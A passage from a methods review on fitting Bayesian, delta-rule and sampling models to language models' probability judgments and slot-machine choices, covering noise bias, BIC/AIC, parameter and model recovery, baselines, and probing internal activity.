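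Variation between prompts is different again, since the researcher chooses the wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the two sources by asking each question ten times in the same words, and then once in each of 30 wordings at temperature 0. A similar design could test each candidate:

| Possible sample | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
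| Choice of answer token | Nothing; read all the token probabilities | The most probable answers obey the identities, but the averages don't |
| Written reasoning | The reasoning, with the prompt fixed | Considering more cases weakens the pull towards 0.5 |
| Response to the wording | The wording, with token probabilities read each time | The exact averages scatter between wordings in an inverted U |
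| Something inside one forward pass | Wording and reasoning | The same pull remains in every exact average |

A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces the probabilities for one token. The last result would be equally consistent with sampling inside the network and with a fixed distortion, so behaviour alone can't distinguish the two explanations in that case.

Several estimates given in one reply are not independent samples, because each depends on those before it. When Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%. Their weighted average was 1.925%, almost the same as the 2% it gave as a single answer in another call. The five estimates look like a range spread around one judgment.

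Human samples probably depend on one another too, since the case that comes to mind next tends to resemble the last one. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* adds this dependence to the theory. It can explain why people's estimate for death "from heart attack, cancer or other natural causes" differs from their estimate for natural causes in general. The examples determine where the search of memory starts, and a short search stays near its starting point. The plain Bayesian Sampler has no starting point, so it can't reproduce this effect.

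No published study seems to have fitted the autocorrelated version to a language model, although *The samplr package* provides software for simulating both versions. The closest evidence is *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), in which models generated random numbers one after another. Successive numbers were only weakly correlated when the prompt included all the earlier ones, but there were strong biases when it included only the last one. Because the prompt explicitly asked for random numbers, these results don't show whether a model samples when it judges a probability. A test of that would give a model typical and atypical examples of the same category and check whether its probability estimates move in opposite directions.

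### How noise imitates bias

Noise can also distort the weights in Grether's regression, even when the language model updates perfectly. Suppose its true prior log-odds, x, have a variance of 1 across items, and the prior it reports is x + u, where u is independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The true prior weight is 1, and the evidence varies independently of the prior. The regression estimates

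slope = covariance(reported prior, posterior) / variance(reported prior) = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Noise in the predictor increases its variance but not its covariance with the posterior, which shrinks the estimated slope. The researcher would then report base-rate neglect in a model that has none. Noise in the posterior does not have this effect, because errors in the outcome add scatter but leave the slope unbiased (*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, 2025).

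The error can also affect the evidence weight. If the log likelihood ratios also have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the true prior, the estimated prior weight falls to 0.6 and the evidence weight rises to 1.2. The fit then attributes some of the prior's effect to the evidence, and the language model appears to neglect base rates and over-infer at once. The same noise biases the martingale slope, a test of whether the current belief predicts the next change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this bias.

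The problem arises mainly when the prior and posterior come from separate calls. If the model's reported prior stays in the context and the model updates from that number, the noise is part of the prior it uses. Noise can also be in the observer's own representation of the prior, rather than in the report. If that noise has a variance of 0.5, the observer should give the prior a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), the same 0.67, because the prior is less reliable. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, a noisy-sampling model based on this idea fitted 267 people about as well as a model with free weights. Averaging the reports would raise the estimated weight if the noise were only in the reporting, but not if the observer gave the prior less weight.

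With four independent reports per item, the noise variance falls to 0.125 and the estimated weight rises to 0.89. With ten, the estimate is 0.95. But repeating one wording reduces only the noise that changes between repeats. If wording accounts for 0.3 of a single report's noise variance of 0.5, ten identical prompts leave a noise variance of 0.32 and an estimate of 0.76, whereas ten different wordings again give 0.95. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging reduces only the variation that the design samples. Exact averages from token probabilities remove decoding noise but not the effects of wording.

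With two reports per item, the researcher can correct for noise even if it isn't small. If the reports' errors are independent, the covariance between the reports estimates the variance of the true prior. The researcher divides the covariance between the second report and the posterior by the covariance between the two reports, which gives 1/1 in the example. Statisticians call the second report an instrument. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) studies a related method that splits a set of indicators into two noisy measures. In its simulations, the standard correction overcorrected, and a further adjustment left almost no bias.

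If the prompt states the prior, that number can serve as the instrument. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) did this with people, using the actual prior to correct for errors in the priors they reported. A language model may start from a different prior than the stated one, as Gupta and colleagues found with coins, but the correction still works if the stated prior shifts the model's own prior and affects the posterior only through it. When the prompt states no prior, a useful alternative is to ask the model for its prior in two different wordings. The two questions must go in separate calls, because a model with its first answer in context may repeat that answer along with its error.

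## Comparing models and testing whether the data can separate them

Suppose a language model is shown red, red, blue and red balls drawn from one of the two urns, and gives a probability of about 0.74 that it is the red-rich urn. The Bayesian answer is 0.845, so the model looks cautious. At least three of the rules described so far predict an answer near 0.74. An evidence weight of 0.5 gives 0.700 because it discounts every ball. A leaky accumulator with a memory decay λ of 0.3 gives 0.737 because the early red balls count for less. A Bayesian Sampler with five samples and a prior count of 1 updates perfectly, but its reports average 0.746.

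Other evidence separates them:

| Balls drawn | Bayes' rule | Evidence weight 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | Bayesian Sampler (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue, red | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| blue, red, red, red | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.831 | 0.746 |
| red, red, red, blue | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.746 |
| one red | 0.700 | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.643 |
| ten reds | 0.9998 | 0.986 | 0.957 | 0.857 |

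Moving the blue ball to a different place in the sequence changes only the leaky accumulator's answer. After a single red ball, the accumulator gives the same answer as Bayes' rule because no evidence has faded yet. After ten red balls, the half-weight observer's answer is close to certainty, while the sampler's stays at its ceiling.

Repeating the question helps a little in telling the rules apart. For the original draws, the sampler would give 0.857 about 43% of the time, 0.714 about 40% and 0.571 about 15%. The other two rules each give one fixed answer, so a fit has to add noise to them to explain any variation. But decoding temperature also makes answers vary, so variation alone is weak evidence for the sampler.

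These comparisons hold the parameters fixed, but a real fit would adjust them. With an evidence weight of 0.64, the distorted observer matches the sampler's 0.746 exactly. But no single weight matches the sampler on every sequence, because the weight would have to be 0.69 after one red ball and 0.21 after ten. A researcher who collected only the original sequence could not tell the two models apart.

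Sometimes no data can separate two rules. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a symmetric game with two slot machines, a Bayesian learner has the same expectations and makes the same choices as a delta rule whose learning rate changes appropriately from trial to trial. In that game, the two rules are different descriptions of the same learner.

### Scoring the fits

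Raw likelihood favours the rule with more free parameters, so researchers subtract a charge for each one. The two most common scores are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Wilson and Collins use in their guide, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln(number of answers)

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × (number of parameters)

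Lower is better for both. As *dynConfiR*, a paper on software for models of confidence, explains, such scores approximate the evidence for each model and can be converted into model weights. For two rules that were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the one with the lower BIC is

1 / (1 + e^(−difference in BIC / 2))

In a game of 96 choices, the length that Schubert and colleagues used with Claude, BIC adds a penalty of ln 96, or 4.56 points, for one extra parameter. For the rule with the extra parameter to reach a probability of 0.93 against the simpler rule, the odds must be 13.3 to 1, which requires a BIC 5.17 points lower. The rule must therefore make up 9.74 points in total, and because BIC counts the log-likelihood twice, its log-likelihood must be about 4.9 higher. This means making each choice about 5% more probable on average. AIC's penalty is only 2 points, so the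 same gain would give that rule a weight of 0.98.

With 96 choices, the larger rule has the better AIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, and the better BIC if it raises it by more than 2.28. Between those values, the two scores favor different rules. AIC estimates how well a rule would predict new data of the same kind, while BIC approximates the probability of the data under each rule before its parameters are known. More data usually resolves the disagreement. If the extra parameter adds 0.02 to the log-likelihood per choice, the total gain is 1.9 with 96 choices, and the scores still favor different rules. With 960 choices the gain is 19, and both favor the larger rule.

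Held-out likelihood tests prediction directly. The researcher fits each rule to part of the data and calculates the probability it gives to the rest, so a parameter that only fits noise in the first part does not improve the score. In a learning game each choice depends on the earlier ones, so it is safer to hold out whole games than single choices. With language models, a rule can also score well by fitting the quirks of a prompt that appears in both parts. Holding out whole items avoids this, and holding out a different order or strength of evidence is a harder test. A rule may have the best BIC but predict worse than its rivals on that harder test, which usually means that it summarises the original prompts well but describes the updating badly.

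In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki used two of these scores on more than 20 language models. At a decoding temperature of 0, the models judged probabilities in problems where two causes can produce one effect. Dettki used AIC to decide, for each language model, whether the two causes needed separate strengths or could share one, and then measured how well the fit predicted held-out answers.

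A rule without noise cannot be scored by likelihood. If it always chooses the likelier urn, a single answer for the other urn has probability zero, and the log-likelihood is minus infinity. Ostwald and colleagues therefore distinguish the rule's decision from the observed action and estimate how often the two differ. A rule fitted to a language model at temperature 0 also needs this error term, which then represents the rule's failure to predict the model's answers, not randomness in the model.

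### Fifty runs are not fifty participants

Psychologists usually compare rules across a group of people. *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies* distinguishes fixed-effects comparisons, which assume that everyone in the group uses the same rule, from random-effects comparisons, which allow different people to use different rules. A random-effects comparison estimates how common each rule is in the population. Researchers usually summarise the result with the exceedance probability. *VBA*, a paper on a modelling toolbox, describes this as the probability that a given rule is more common than any other rule in the comparison.

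In a small group, one rule can look more common by luck. The protected exceedance probability corrects for this. For K rules, *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* gives it as

protected value = (1 − BOR) × exceedance probability + BOR / K

The Bayesian omnibus risk (BOR) is the posterior probability that all the rules are equally common. With three rules and a BOR of 0.4, an exceedance probability of 0.95 corresponds to a protected exceedance probability of only 0.70.

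None of this helps if the "members" are runs of one deterministic language model. Suppose that in one run of 96 choices, adding a parameter to a rule raises its log-likelihood by 1. The smaller rule then has the better BIC, by 2.56 points. If the researcher collects 50 identical runs, using a temperature of 0 and the same payouts, the gain in log-likelihood becomes 50, while the penalty for the extra parameter rises only from 4.56 to 8.48. The larger rule now has the better BIC, by 91.5 points, although the repeated runs add no information.

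Random effects don't prevent this. If the two rules have the same number of parameters, a gain of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 for one copy. If we first assume that every split of the population between the two rules is equally likely, the exceedance probability is 0.62 after one copy and above 0.99999999 after fifty. The protected exceedance probability won't correct the error either, because the copies agree perfectly, which looks like strong evidence against equal frequencies.

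Runs with new payouts or new draws are more informative because they test the language model on new questions, but they are still evidence about only one language model. A group comparison makes sense when the members are different language models, though versions from the same company are not fully independent. Reporting a separate comparison for each language model, as Dettki did, is simpler and involves a weaker claim.

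### Recovering known parameters

Before interpreting fitted parameters, the researcher should check that the fitting method can recover known values. This check, called parameter recovery, involves simulating answers from the rule with chosen parameter values, fitting the rule to those answers, and comparing the fitted values with the chosen ones. The simulation must copy the real design, including the number of answers and the sequences of evidence. Wilson and Collins advise plotting the fitted values against the chosen ones, because the overall correlation can be fairly high even when recovery fails in part of the range. They also advise checking whether the fitted parameters are correlated with one another when the chosen ones were not. Such a correlation means that the fit can partly offset a change in one parameter by changing another.

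In their own example, a simulated player made 1,000 choices between two machines, one that paid out 20% of the time and one that paid out 80% of the time. The fit recovered choice sharpness well only between about 1 and 10. Above that, the player nearly always takes the better machine, so higher values hardly change the choices. Language models often have a sharpness above 10. Hayes and colleagues found an average of 20 in one setting, so a recovery study for language models has to include values that high.

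In a second example, Wilson and Collins simulated players who preferred one side of the screen and fitted their choices with and without a term for that preference. The preference itself was of no interest, but leaving out the term made the estimates of both learning rate and sharpness much worse. Hayes and colleagues included a similar term in their fits, a bonus for the first-listed machine.

A recovery test is a best case, since the fitted rule is the one that produced the data. Passing it shows that the design is informative if the rule is right, but not that the language model follows the rule.

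*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) reports a thorough recovery study of a model of choice and then applies the model to language models. The model has three components: beliefs about each option's outcomes, utilities for those outcomes, and a sensitivity, which is the choice sharpness of earlier sections applied to expected utility. Sensitivity was recovered well, with the 90% interval containing the true value in 45 of 50 simulated datasets, although the intervals were wider for the highest values.

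Fitting the model barely recovered beliefs or utilities. Choices depend only on their product, so an 80% chance of something worth 0.5 has the same expected utility as a 50% chance of something worth 0.8. In theory, adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities recoverable, because choices between those gambles don't depend on beliefs. Helzner tested this by replacing 25 of 50 choices with such gambles, but over 100 simulations the intervals for the utilities shrank by only 0.8%. By comparison, doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in sensitivity by 27%. Even if a parameter is provably recoverable from unlimited data, it may not be recoverable from an experiment of any practical size.

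Simulation-based calibration, a popular check, did not detect the problem. It draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, refits the model, and tests whether the true values fall evenly across the fitted distributions. All the parameters passed in 999 simulations. The check can find faulty code and misleading intervals, but it can't detect uninformative data. The true values are drawn from the prior, so a fit that returned the prior unchanged would also pass.

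Helzner then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two tasks, sorting insurance claims and choosing between urn gambles, at five decoding temperatures. Each setting had about 100 problems, shown in three orders, for 300 choices. The beliefs had 64 or 96 free parameters, but the problems drew on only 30 items, which can provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, so repeating the problems could not have determined the beliefs. The fits supported an effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner treats the other two as inconclusive rather than as showing no effect, which is right for a design with limited resolution. All the comparisons are within one task, because the size of the sensitivity depends on the prior and on how far apart the options are.

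### Recovering the right model

Model recovery tests whether the data can separate the candidate rules. The researcher simulates data from each rule, fits every rule to each dataset, and records which one scores best. The results form a confusion table, with rows for the rule that generated the data and columns for the rule that scored best.

The three cautious rules provide a small example. Fix their parameters at the values above, use the sampler's average as its prediction, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds to every answer. Suppose the design consists of two answers to the original sequence. The rounded percentages are:

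| Rule that produced the answers | Evidence weight wins | Recency wins | Sampler wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence weight 0.5 | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Recency, λ = 0.3 | 40 | 13 | 47 |
| Bayesian Sampler | 35 | 13 | 53 |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, and recency does worse than that because its prediction lies between the other two. Now replace the two answers with one for red, red, red, blue and one for ten reds:

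| Rule that produced the answers | Evidence weight wins | Recency wins | Sampler wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence weight 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Recency, λ = 0.3 | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| Bayesian Sampler | 0 | 8 | 92 |

The number of answers and the noise are the same, so all of the improvement comes from the choice of evidence. The contrast would be greater if the parameters were free, because each rule could then match the average answer to the original sequence exactly.

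A researcher with real data knows which rule won but not which rule produced the answers, so they need to read the table down its columns. When the sampler wins under the poor design, the probability that it produced the answers is 53/(28 + 47 + 53), or 41%, if all three rules were equally likely beforehand. Under the better design, it is 92%. Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities the inversion matrix. In their slot-machine example, the random rule always won when the player was random, but a win for it meant only a 54% chance that the player was random, because noisy learners often looked random too. The rule that combined learning with habit won for only 30% of the players who used it, but when it won, there was a 97% chance that the player had used it.

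Results on this test vary widely between studies. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compared 12 rules for how people revise their estimates of risk. It simulated data using parameters fitted to the participants and reports strong recovery for nearly all the rules, including the two that mattered most, a biased rule resembling a delta rule and a Bayesian one.

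Short records of stated beliefs can do much worse. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person had ten trials per task. After each trial they learned whether the AI had been right and stated how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers fitted 18 rules to every ten-trial record, then simulated 25 records from each rule they tested for recovery. This is how often the rule that produced a record also won:

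| Rule | Recovered, by BIC | Recovered, by corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Belief never changes | 60% | 64% |
| Bayesian, but reports only large changes | 48% | 52% |
| Separate learning rates for good and bad news | 40% | 44% |
| Weighted Bayesian with sticky reports | 16% | 12% |
| Weighted Bayesian | 8% | 8% |
| Weighted Bayesian with forgetting | 4% | 4% |
| Weighted Bayesian with coarse rounding | 4% | 4% |

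Picking one of 18 rules at random would succeed about 6% of the time, so the bottom three rows are no better than chance. The two scores never differ by more than one simulated record. With only 25 records, even the 60% success rate is uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the winning rules as descriptions of patterns in the reports rather than diagnoses of individuals.

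They favour BIC because they consider it conservative in short records, but with ten answers it isn't especially strict. Its penalty is 2.3 points per parameter, or 4.6 for two, compared with 5.7 for two under the corrected AIC, which includes an extra penalty for small samples.

The same data contain another pattern that can be mistaken for caution. On average, people's reports moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (a slope of 0.494), which looks like an evidence weight of 0.5. But 67% of the reports did not move at all, and among those that did, the slope was 0.949. Selecting the reports that moved inflates the second figure, as Biswas and colleagues warn, so it doesn't prove that people's underlying updating was nearly Bayesian. Still, the average describes few of the individual updates. A language model that answers in multiples of five could produce the same pattern, and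 a regression on its answers would make it look as if the model discounted all evidence equally.

### Baselines and the best of a poor set

Every comparison should include trivial rules as baselines. For choices, these rules are to prefer one option throughout, to repeat the last choice, and to stay after a win but switch after a loss. For stated probabilities, they are to give a constant answer, to leave the prior unchanged, and to copy the latest outcome.

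A learning rule can struggle to outperform a fixed preference for one option. Random guessing on 96 choices between two options has a log-likelihood of −66.5. Suppose a delta rule with two parameters reaches −47. If the language model picked one option 80% of the time, a rule that assigns that option a constant probability of 80%, regardless of payouts, reaches −48 with a single parameter. Its BIC is lower, at 100.6 against 103.1 for the delta rule. The delta rule's learning rate would then reflect a preference for one option rather than learning from payouts. This is a risk with language models that settle on one option, as in the planets game.

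The best rule in a comparison may still be a bad one, because the comparison covers only the rules it includes. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, the rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news performed best on 171 of 656 records when each rule generated the whole sequence from the starting belief. Adding five more rules to the comparison reduced that number to 88. The added rules had an advantage because they used each person's actual previous report and predicted only the next change.

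Because of that advantage, a good score needs a further check. Fits normally predict each answer from what the participant did before it. To see whether the rule can produce the behaviour by itself, the researcher runs it on its own earlier choices instead. Wilson and Collins illustrate the difference with an example from Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin, who argued in 2017 that modellers should try to falsify their winning models. A simulated learner plays a game in which the good option turns bad and later good again. A rule that merely repeats earlier choices fits this learner better than one that stays after wins and switches after losses, because the learner tends to repeat its choices. But when the repetition rule runs on its own choices, it ignores the payouts and never follows a reversal, which is the behaviour the game is meant to test.

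The losing rule's poor score shows that it also misses something. The sensible next step is to try a rule with both learning and repetition, like the hybrid that Sugawara and Katahira fitted.

A fitted rule can also assign a high likelihood to a participant's choices and still be wrong. In another example from Wilson and Collins, the correct action depends on which picture appears. One simulated learner sees the pictures and chooses noisily, while a second can't see them and chooses consistently. A rule that uses the pictures correctly describes the first learner, but it assigns a higher likelihood to the second learner's choices because consistent choices are easier to predict. When the rule generates its own choices with the parameters fitted to the second learner, it learns much faster than that learner did. Likelihood per answer therefore can't serve as an absolute measure of how well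 a rule describes a participant, since it depends on how noisy the participant is.

Which statistic to compare between real and simulated data depends on the question. Guiomar and colleagues tracked how probable the chosen button was, given the evidence, in each round of real games and of games simulated from their fitted model. After 15 presses, GPT-5's final choice had an average probability of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it, and a fitted model should reproduce that gap as well as the overall success rate. Biswas and colleagues checked how often reports stayed the same, which was 67% of the time. The plain Bayesian rule predicted 5%, the rule that never moves predicted 100%, and the weighted Bayesian rule with coarse rounding matched the real figure almost exactly. Yet that last rule fit best for under 5% of the records, and it had been nearly impossible to identify in the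 recovery study. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* describes model comparison and this kind of falsification as complementary, and here they favor different rules. Ten longer records with varied evidence might do more to show which rule is right than hundreds more of the same kind.

### The order of checks

1. Simulate every candidate rule on the planned prompts. If the predictions barely differ, change the prompts.
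2. Run parameter and model recovery with the planned number of answers and a realistic amount of noise.
3. Collect the data and look for the effect without a model, for example by comparing answers to the same balls in two orders. Wilson and Collins see almost no point in fitting if nothing shows up here.
4. Fit all the candidates and the simple baselines, starting each search from several places.
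5. Repeat the recovery studies around the fitted values, which may lie outside the range tried earlier.
6. Compare the rules by BIC, AIC and the likelihood of held-out items, separately for each language model. Where the scores disagree, report the disagreement.
7. Let the winning rule run alone, and check that it reproduces the effect found in step 3.
8. Interpret only the parameters that the design can recover, and publish the confusion table with them.

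## Testing whether the fitted model describes the internal computation

A rule that passes all these checks predicts a language model's choices, but many researchers also want it to explain the mechanism behind them. Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model to choices in the planets game to explain them "mechanistically". *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, the 2025 published version of the larger bandit study by Hayes and colleagues, presents its rules as "an interpretable, mechanistic account" of in-context learning. Guiomar and colleagues more cautiously write that the explanations from their fitted model "remain behavioral".

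For the delta rule, the argument from fit to mechanism goes like this:

1. The delta rule predicts the language model's choices better than its rivals do.
2. It would also predict how the choices would change if the payouts had been different.
3. No other procedure would produce the same choices.
4. Therefore the language model keeps a value for each machine, compares it with each payout, and moves it by a fixed fraction of the difference.

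Model comparison can support the claim about prediction. In the model-recovery study by Hayes and colleagues, it identified the correct rule out of eight 66% of the time on average. When it chose the wrong rule, it almost always chose a simpler one that encoded rewards in the same way as the correct rule. The claims about changed payouts and about other procedures need different evidence.

### A running value or a weighted average

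The delta rule seems to require a memory, because each estimate starts from the previous one. But the previous estimate came from the same formula, so we can substitute that formula into the current one, and keep going back until only the outcomes and the starting estimate remain. After n outcomes, this gives

estimate = α × latest outcome + α(1 − α) × the one before + α(1 − α)² × the one before that + … + (1 − α)ⁿ × starting estimate

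The estimate is a weighted average of everything that has happened, with weights that shrink by the same factor at each step back. For the draws red, red, blue, red, with α at 0.3:

| Item | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| Ball 1, red | 1 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Ball 2, red | 1 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Ball 3, blue | 0 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Ball 4, red | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
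| Total | | 1.000 | 0.670 |

The total is the same 0.670 that the step-by-step version gave.

A transformer is well suited to calculating such an average directly. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. If the score falls by 0.357 for each step back in the record, each outcome gets 0.7 times the weight of the one after it. If the head also puts the leftover weight on the instructions, as a stand-in for the starting estimate, it outputs 0.670 in one step, without computing the intermediate estimates of 0.65, 0.755 and 0.529.

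Because the two procedures agree for every sequence of outcomes, more games could not distinguish them. Choices can only rule out particular versions of the weighted average. Suppose a player tries a machine in rounds 1 and 10 but not in between. Under the delta rule, the older payout still gets 0.7 times the weight of the newer one, because a machine's value changes only when it is played. A head whose scores fell with every round would give the older payout only 0.04 times the weight. But a head whose scores fell only with each play of that machine would match the delta rule.

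A transformer's structure also makes the literal version of the delta rule unlikely in long games. Within one pass through the network, a layer can use only what lower layers have already computed, so a chain of updates that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than the number of layers. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so in a game of 100 choices it could not update one machine's value 90 times, one after another, unless it wrote down its estimates along the way. Otherwise, it would have to combine several outcomes at once, as the weighted average does.

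*Reward Is Enough* (2025) gave Qwen3-32B a series of its own creative writing attempts, each with a score of 1 or 10. Many attention heads in the last 32 layers attended more to the attempts with high scores, while others attended more to those with low scores. These are only correlations, and creative writing is a very different task from choosing slot machines, but they suggest another source for the unequal learning rates that Schubert and colleagues found. If a head gave each win three times the weight of each loss, a machine that wins half the time would get an estimate of about 0.75. A delta rule whose learning rate for good surprises is three times its rate for bad ones also averages 0.75 on that machine. A researcher could therefore infer unequal learning rates from a model that only attends more to wins.

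### Accurate predictions and the wrong response

The games held out from a fit come from the same player as the fitted games, so choices and payouts are related in the same way in both. To test whether a rule captures the effect of the payouts, the researcher has to change the payouts and keep everything else the same.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) did this with simulated players, whose true rule was known. In this study, the language model, a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, is the model of behaviour, as the delta rule is in the other studies, and not the subject. Xie trained it to predict the simulated players' next choices and compared it with a simple delta rule that used one learning rate and one choice sharpness for all players.

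In the first task, the players chose among four machines whose payouts drifted over 200 rounds. In the second, they chose squares on a five-by-five grid where neighbouring squares had similar payouts. After fitting, Xie replaced the payouts in each player's record with another player's, but kept the original choices. The table covers the players whose rule depended only on rewards. Loss is the average negative log-likelihood per choice, and response error is how far a predictor's change in choice probabilities was from the true rule's change. Lower values are better for both.

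| Predictor | Loss, drifting machines | Response error, drifting machines | Loss, grid | Response error, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple delta rule | 0.556 | 0.407 | 2.182 | 0.487 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.539 | 1.946 | 0.368 |
| True rule | 0.356 | 0 | 1.841 | 0 |

With the drifting machines, LLaMA predicted the choices much better than the delta rule but responded less faithfully to the swap, which raised the true rule's loss by 2.067 and LLaMA's by 0.194. On the grid, LLaMA was better on both measures, probably because the delta rule learned about each square separately and could not generalise to neighbouring squares.

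LLaMA could predict well without relying much on the payouts because the choices contain a lot of information about them. A player who keeps returning to a machine has probably done well there. A version of LLaMA that Xie trained without any payouts still had a loss of 0.475, compared with 1.386 for guessing. The players cared only about rewards, but someone who saw how little the swap affected the full version might conclude that they hardly cared about rewards at all.

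The study has some limits. Xie fine-tuned LLaMA only once per condition. The delta rule also had an advantage with the drifting machines because the simulated players updated their values the same way. The size of the response also depends on the edit. In a separate check with the drifting machines, replacing every payout with 50 raised the true rule's loss by about half as much as swapping payouts between players did.

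A fitted rule can also respond correctly to the swap without having the right parameters. When Xie fitted rules of the correct type to individual players in the drifting task, between 85% and 97% of players had several sets of parameter values that fitted exactly equally well. Yet rules of the correct type responded to the swap much as the true rule did. On the grid, the swap raised their loss by 1.444, compared with 1.504 for the true rule.

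None of this is evidence about how LLaMA learns when it plays a game itself, but the same concern applies there. The best predictor of recorded choices may be wrong about what happens when the evidence changes. This is easier to test on a language model than on a person. A researcher can edit the payouts in a model's own record, keep the choices the same, and see whether the probability of the next choice changes as much as the fitted rule predicts. In the planets game, the delta rule predicts a clear change, while a model that repeats its choices out of habit would hardly react. If the delta rule's prediction holds, habit is a poor explanation, but the model could still be using a weighted average.

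### Decoding values and choices

Examining the network's internal activity might settle whether the fitted rule describes its computation. The easiest test is to check whether a quantity from the rule correlates with that activity.

Hayes and colleagues looked for relative value, which compares a payout with the alternative on offer at the time, in the internal activity of gemma-7b. They ran the model through one of their bandit tasks 100 times with each of two prompts and recorded the activity of the 3,072 units in its last layer just before each choice in the new pairs. They then regressed each unit's activity on the differences in absolute and relative value between the two machines.

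| | Plain record | Record that spelled out the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Units that tracked relative value | 3% | 72% |
| Units that tracked absolute value | 19% | 2% |
| Choices of the machine with higher relative value | 61% | 91% |

A player who always picked the better machine would choose the one with higher relative value 62.5% of the time, so with the plain record gemma-7b showed no bias in its overall choices. The activity matches the behaviour in both columns, which is unsurprising because activity in the last layer at that point largely determines the next token. If relative value predicts the choice, any unit that helps produce the choice will also correlate with relative value, whether or not the network calculated it. It would be more informative to analyse a layer well before the output while holding the choice constant.

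Guiomar and colleagues did something similar with gpt-oss-20b in their four-button game. They recorded 50 games each at low and high reasoning effort, and averaged the activity over the last five tokens of reasoning in each round. Probes predicted the model's choice of button with an R² above 0.8, but probes trained at one effort level failed at the other.

They then followed one example game in which the evidence favoured button C until about the eleventh press and button A after that. They calculated the model's average activity when it chose each of the four buttons, and checked which average was closest to its activity in each round. At high effort, the activity moved away from C in round 12, was briefly closest to B, and stayed closest to A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near C throughout. The memory parameters fitted to the model's behaviour had predicted this difference, with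 nearly even weighting at high effort and strong primacy at low effort.

The evidence comes from one game, and Guiomar and colleagues describe it as correlational. They also say they did not try to identify the fitted variables inside the network. By the last five tokens of its reasoning, the model may well have written the letter of the button it was about to press, and the trajectory comes from one of the lowest layers, where activity still depends heavily on the words themselves. So the match might only show that the activity follows the choices, which the behavioural model had already described.

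Rounds in which the button with the most evidence is unavailable can help distinguish the fitted memory from the upcoming choice. In these rounds, the fitted model's memory still holds the most evidence for that button, but the language model has to press a different one. If a probe could recover the fitted memory in those rounds, it would be detecting more than the upcoming choice.

### Internal and stated beliefs

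Researchers can also use probes to compare the information inside a network with what the model reports when asked. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three kinds of game with hidden information: two-player games repeated against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this. They trained linear probes to recover the hidden facts from each model's activity just before it acted, and separately asked the model for the same facts.

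The probes did better than the model's own answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

A probe may infer a quantity itself instead of reading it from the network's activity. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe on the raw facts in the prompt, such as the opponent's past moves. This probe did almost as well as the one trained on the network's activity at recovering the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the share of times the opponent has played each move. It was near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium strategies. The network had therefore done some of the inference before the probe read its activity. A study of fitted values needs the same control, because a delta-rule estimate is a linear function of past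 payouts, which a linear probe could compute itself.

To measure updating, Sobotka and colleagues then regressed the round-to-round change in the decoded log-odds on the change that Bayes' rule requires, much as Imran and colleagues did with token probabilities. In effect, this fits a distorted Bayesian observer to the network's activity instead of its answers. For Llama in the repeated games, the slope was near 1 in early rounds and fell below 1 later. The correlation with the Bayesian updates began higher for decoded beliefs than for stated ones, but by round 10 it had dropped to less than half its initial value.

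The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to decode than those in between. The memory-decay parameter, λ, can't describe this pattern, because the weights it produces either rise or fall steadily through the sequence. The moves that are easier to decode may not have more influence on the choice, but a fit that allows only primacy or recency might misdescribe a model that has both.

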